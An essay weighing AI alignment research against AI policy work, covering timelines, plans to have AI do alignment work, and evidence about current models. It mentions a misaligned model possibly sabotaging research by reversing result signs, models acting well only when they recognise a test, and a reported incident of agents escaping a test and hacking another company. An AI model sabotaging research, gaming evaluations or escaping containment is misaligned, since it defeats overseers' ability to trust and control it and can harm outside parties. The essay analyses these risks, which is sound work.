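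Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at today's pace, and dangerous AI is six years away. The work will be 60% done when that AI arrives. If AI triples the speed of all research, dangerous AI arrives in two years and the alignment work is still 60% done. If AI triples the speed of capabilities research but only doubles that of alignment research, the work is 40% done. In both cases where AI speeds up research, legislators have two years to act instead of six, while elections stay on the same schedule.

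Many companies plan to have AI do much of the alignment work. Dickens calls this "horrifyingly bad" because the companies would be trusting a method of unknown reliability with a problem they doubt people can solve in time. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo, who lists building automated alignment researchers among the field's continuing mistakes because that work is so similar to making AI more capable. In the 2025 exchange, the Anthropic researcher said the main hope was to have each model help align the next one, but worried that a misaligned model could sabotage the research, for example by reversing the sign of some results.

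Whether a model can supervise its successor depends partly on how much more capable the successor is. The Anthropic researcher thought this gap was growing because AI's abilities were improving exponentially. Another researcher replied that this depends on the unit used to measure ability. For example, computer hardware became 100 to 1,000 times faster each decade, but chess programs gained only about 400 rating points per decade. Each decade's programs therefore had about the same advantage over the previous decade's, winning roughly ten games for every loss. This makes the plan look more feasible, though a constant gap could still be too large.

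"Long-term" now describes the possible damage from AI better than it describes alignment research. The second *Have we already lost?* post says that nobody can rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, and alignment researchers are mostly trying to produce something useful within a few years. Franklin's 200-year bequest is therefore very weak evidence about their chances. But a short deadline also hurts any research programme that needs a decade.

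### How well alignment methods work on current models

In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reported that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often per task but companies give it ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents.

Developers have rated the risk from their current models as low. They are judging their own products, but the third *Have we already lost?* post also reports some reassuring signs: models are still fairly bad at acting covertly, and the written reasoning of at least OpenAI's models remains relatively honest.

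Models have also become better at recognizing when they are being tested. The post still calls it plausible that many test results hold in real use. But if a model behaves well because its input looks like a test, the results may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

Researchers draw very different conclusions from the progress so far. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

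Someone can also think both that current models are fairly safe and that the alignment problem is unsolved. The Anthropic researcher in the 2025 exchange thought current models were quite well aligned but expected the problem to become substantially harder.

The third *Have we already lost?* post counted it as good news that nobody had seen a model pursue a consistent goal of its own or deliberately sabotage a company's work. A commenter answered that at least one prominent pessimist hadn't expected to see either of these yet. If optimists had given a 95% chance that models would behave this well so far, and pessimists 80%, someone who started out thinking both sides equally likely to be right should now be only 54% confident in the optimists. The post also came out before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company that July. The escape shows that alignment and containment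 can both fail at a leading company, though it doesn't prove that those agents had hidden goals.

### What each kind of work needs from the other

The first post in the series, *Have we already lost?* (2026), describes the plan that its author and many others had followed since 2024. Companies would promise to stop if their models became too dangerous, which would give researchers more time. Researchers would learn to control models that were useful but not too powerful, then use them to solve the remaining problems. A commenter objected that only one part of the field had followed this plan and that others had pursued different ones.

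According to the author, the voluntary promises and the most ambitious research both went badly, while modest work on existing models went better than expected. So the results varied within alignment research as well as between research and policy. The failure of the promises also left less time for the research that was going well.

In the earlier example, alignment needed ten years of work and dangerous AI was six years away. A law that delayed that AI by two years wouldn't be enough, and neither would a discovery that saved two years of research. Together, they would give researchers eight years to do eight years of work. A funder who asked whether either grant could solve the problem alone would turn both down.

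Ending a pause safely also requires research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that countries stop dangerous AI development until it can go ahead without catastrophic risks. Somebody would have to work out when it could, and MIRI has acknowledged that regulators might find this hard to judge.

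Milder laws depend on research too. Dickens prefers a pause partly because nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction, and Thiergart wanted MIRI to work on the measurements that good rules would need. A law that requires companies to test their models may give people false confidence if a dangerous model can recognise the tests and pass them. Alignment researchers who learn to detect when a model is doing this would make such laws more useful.
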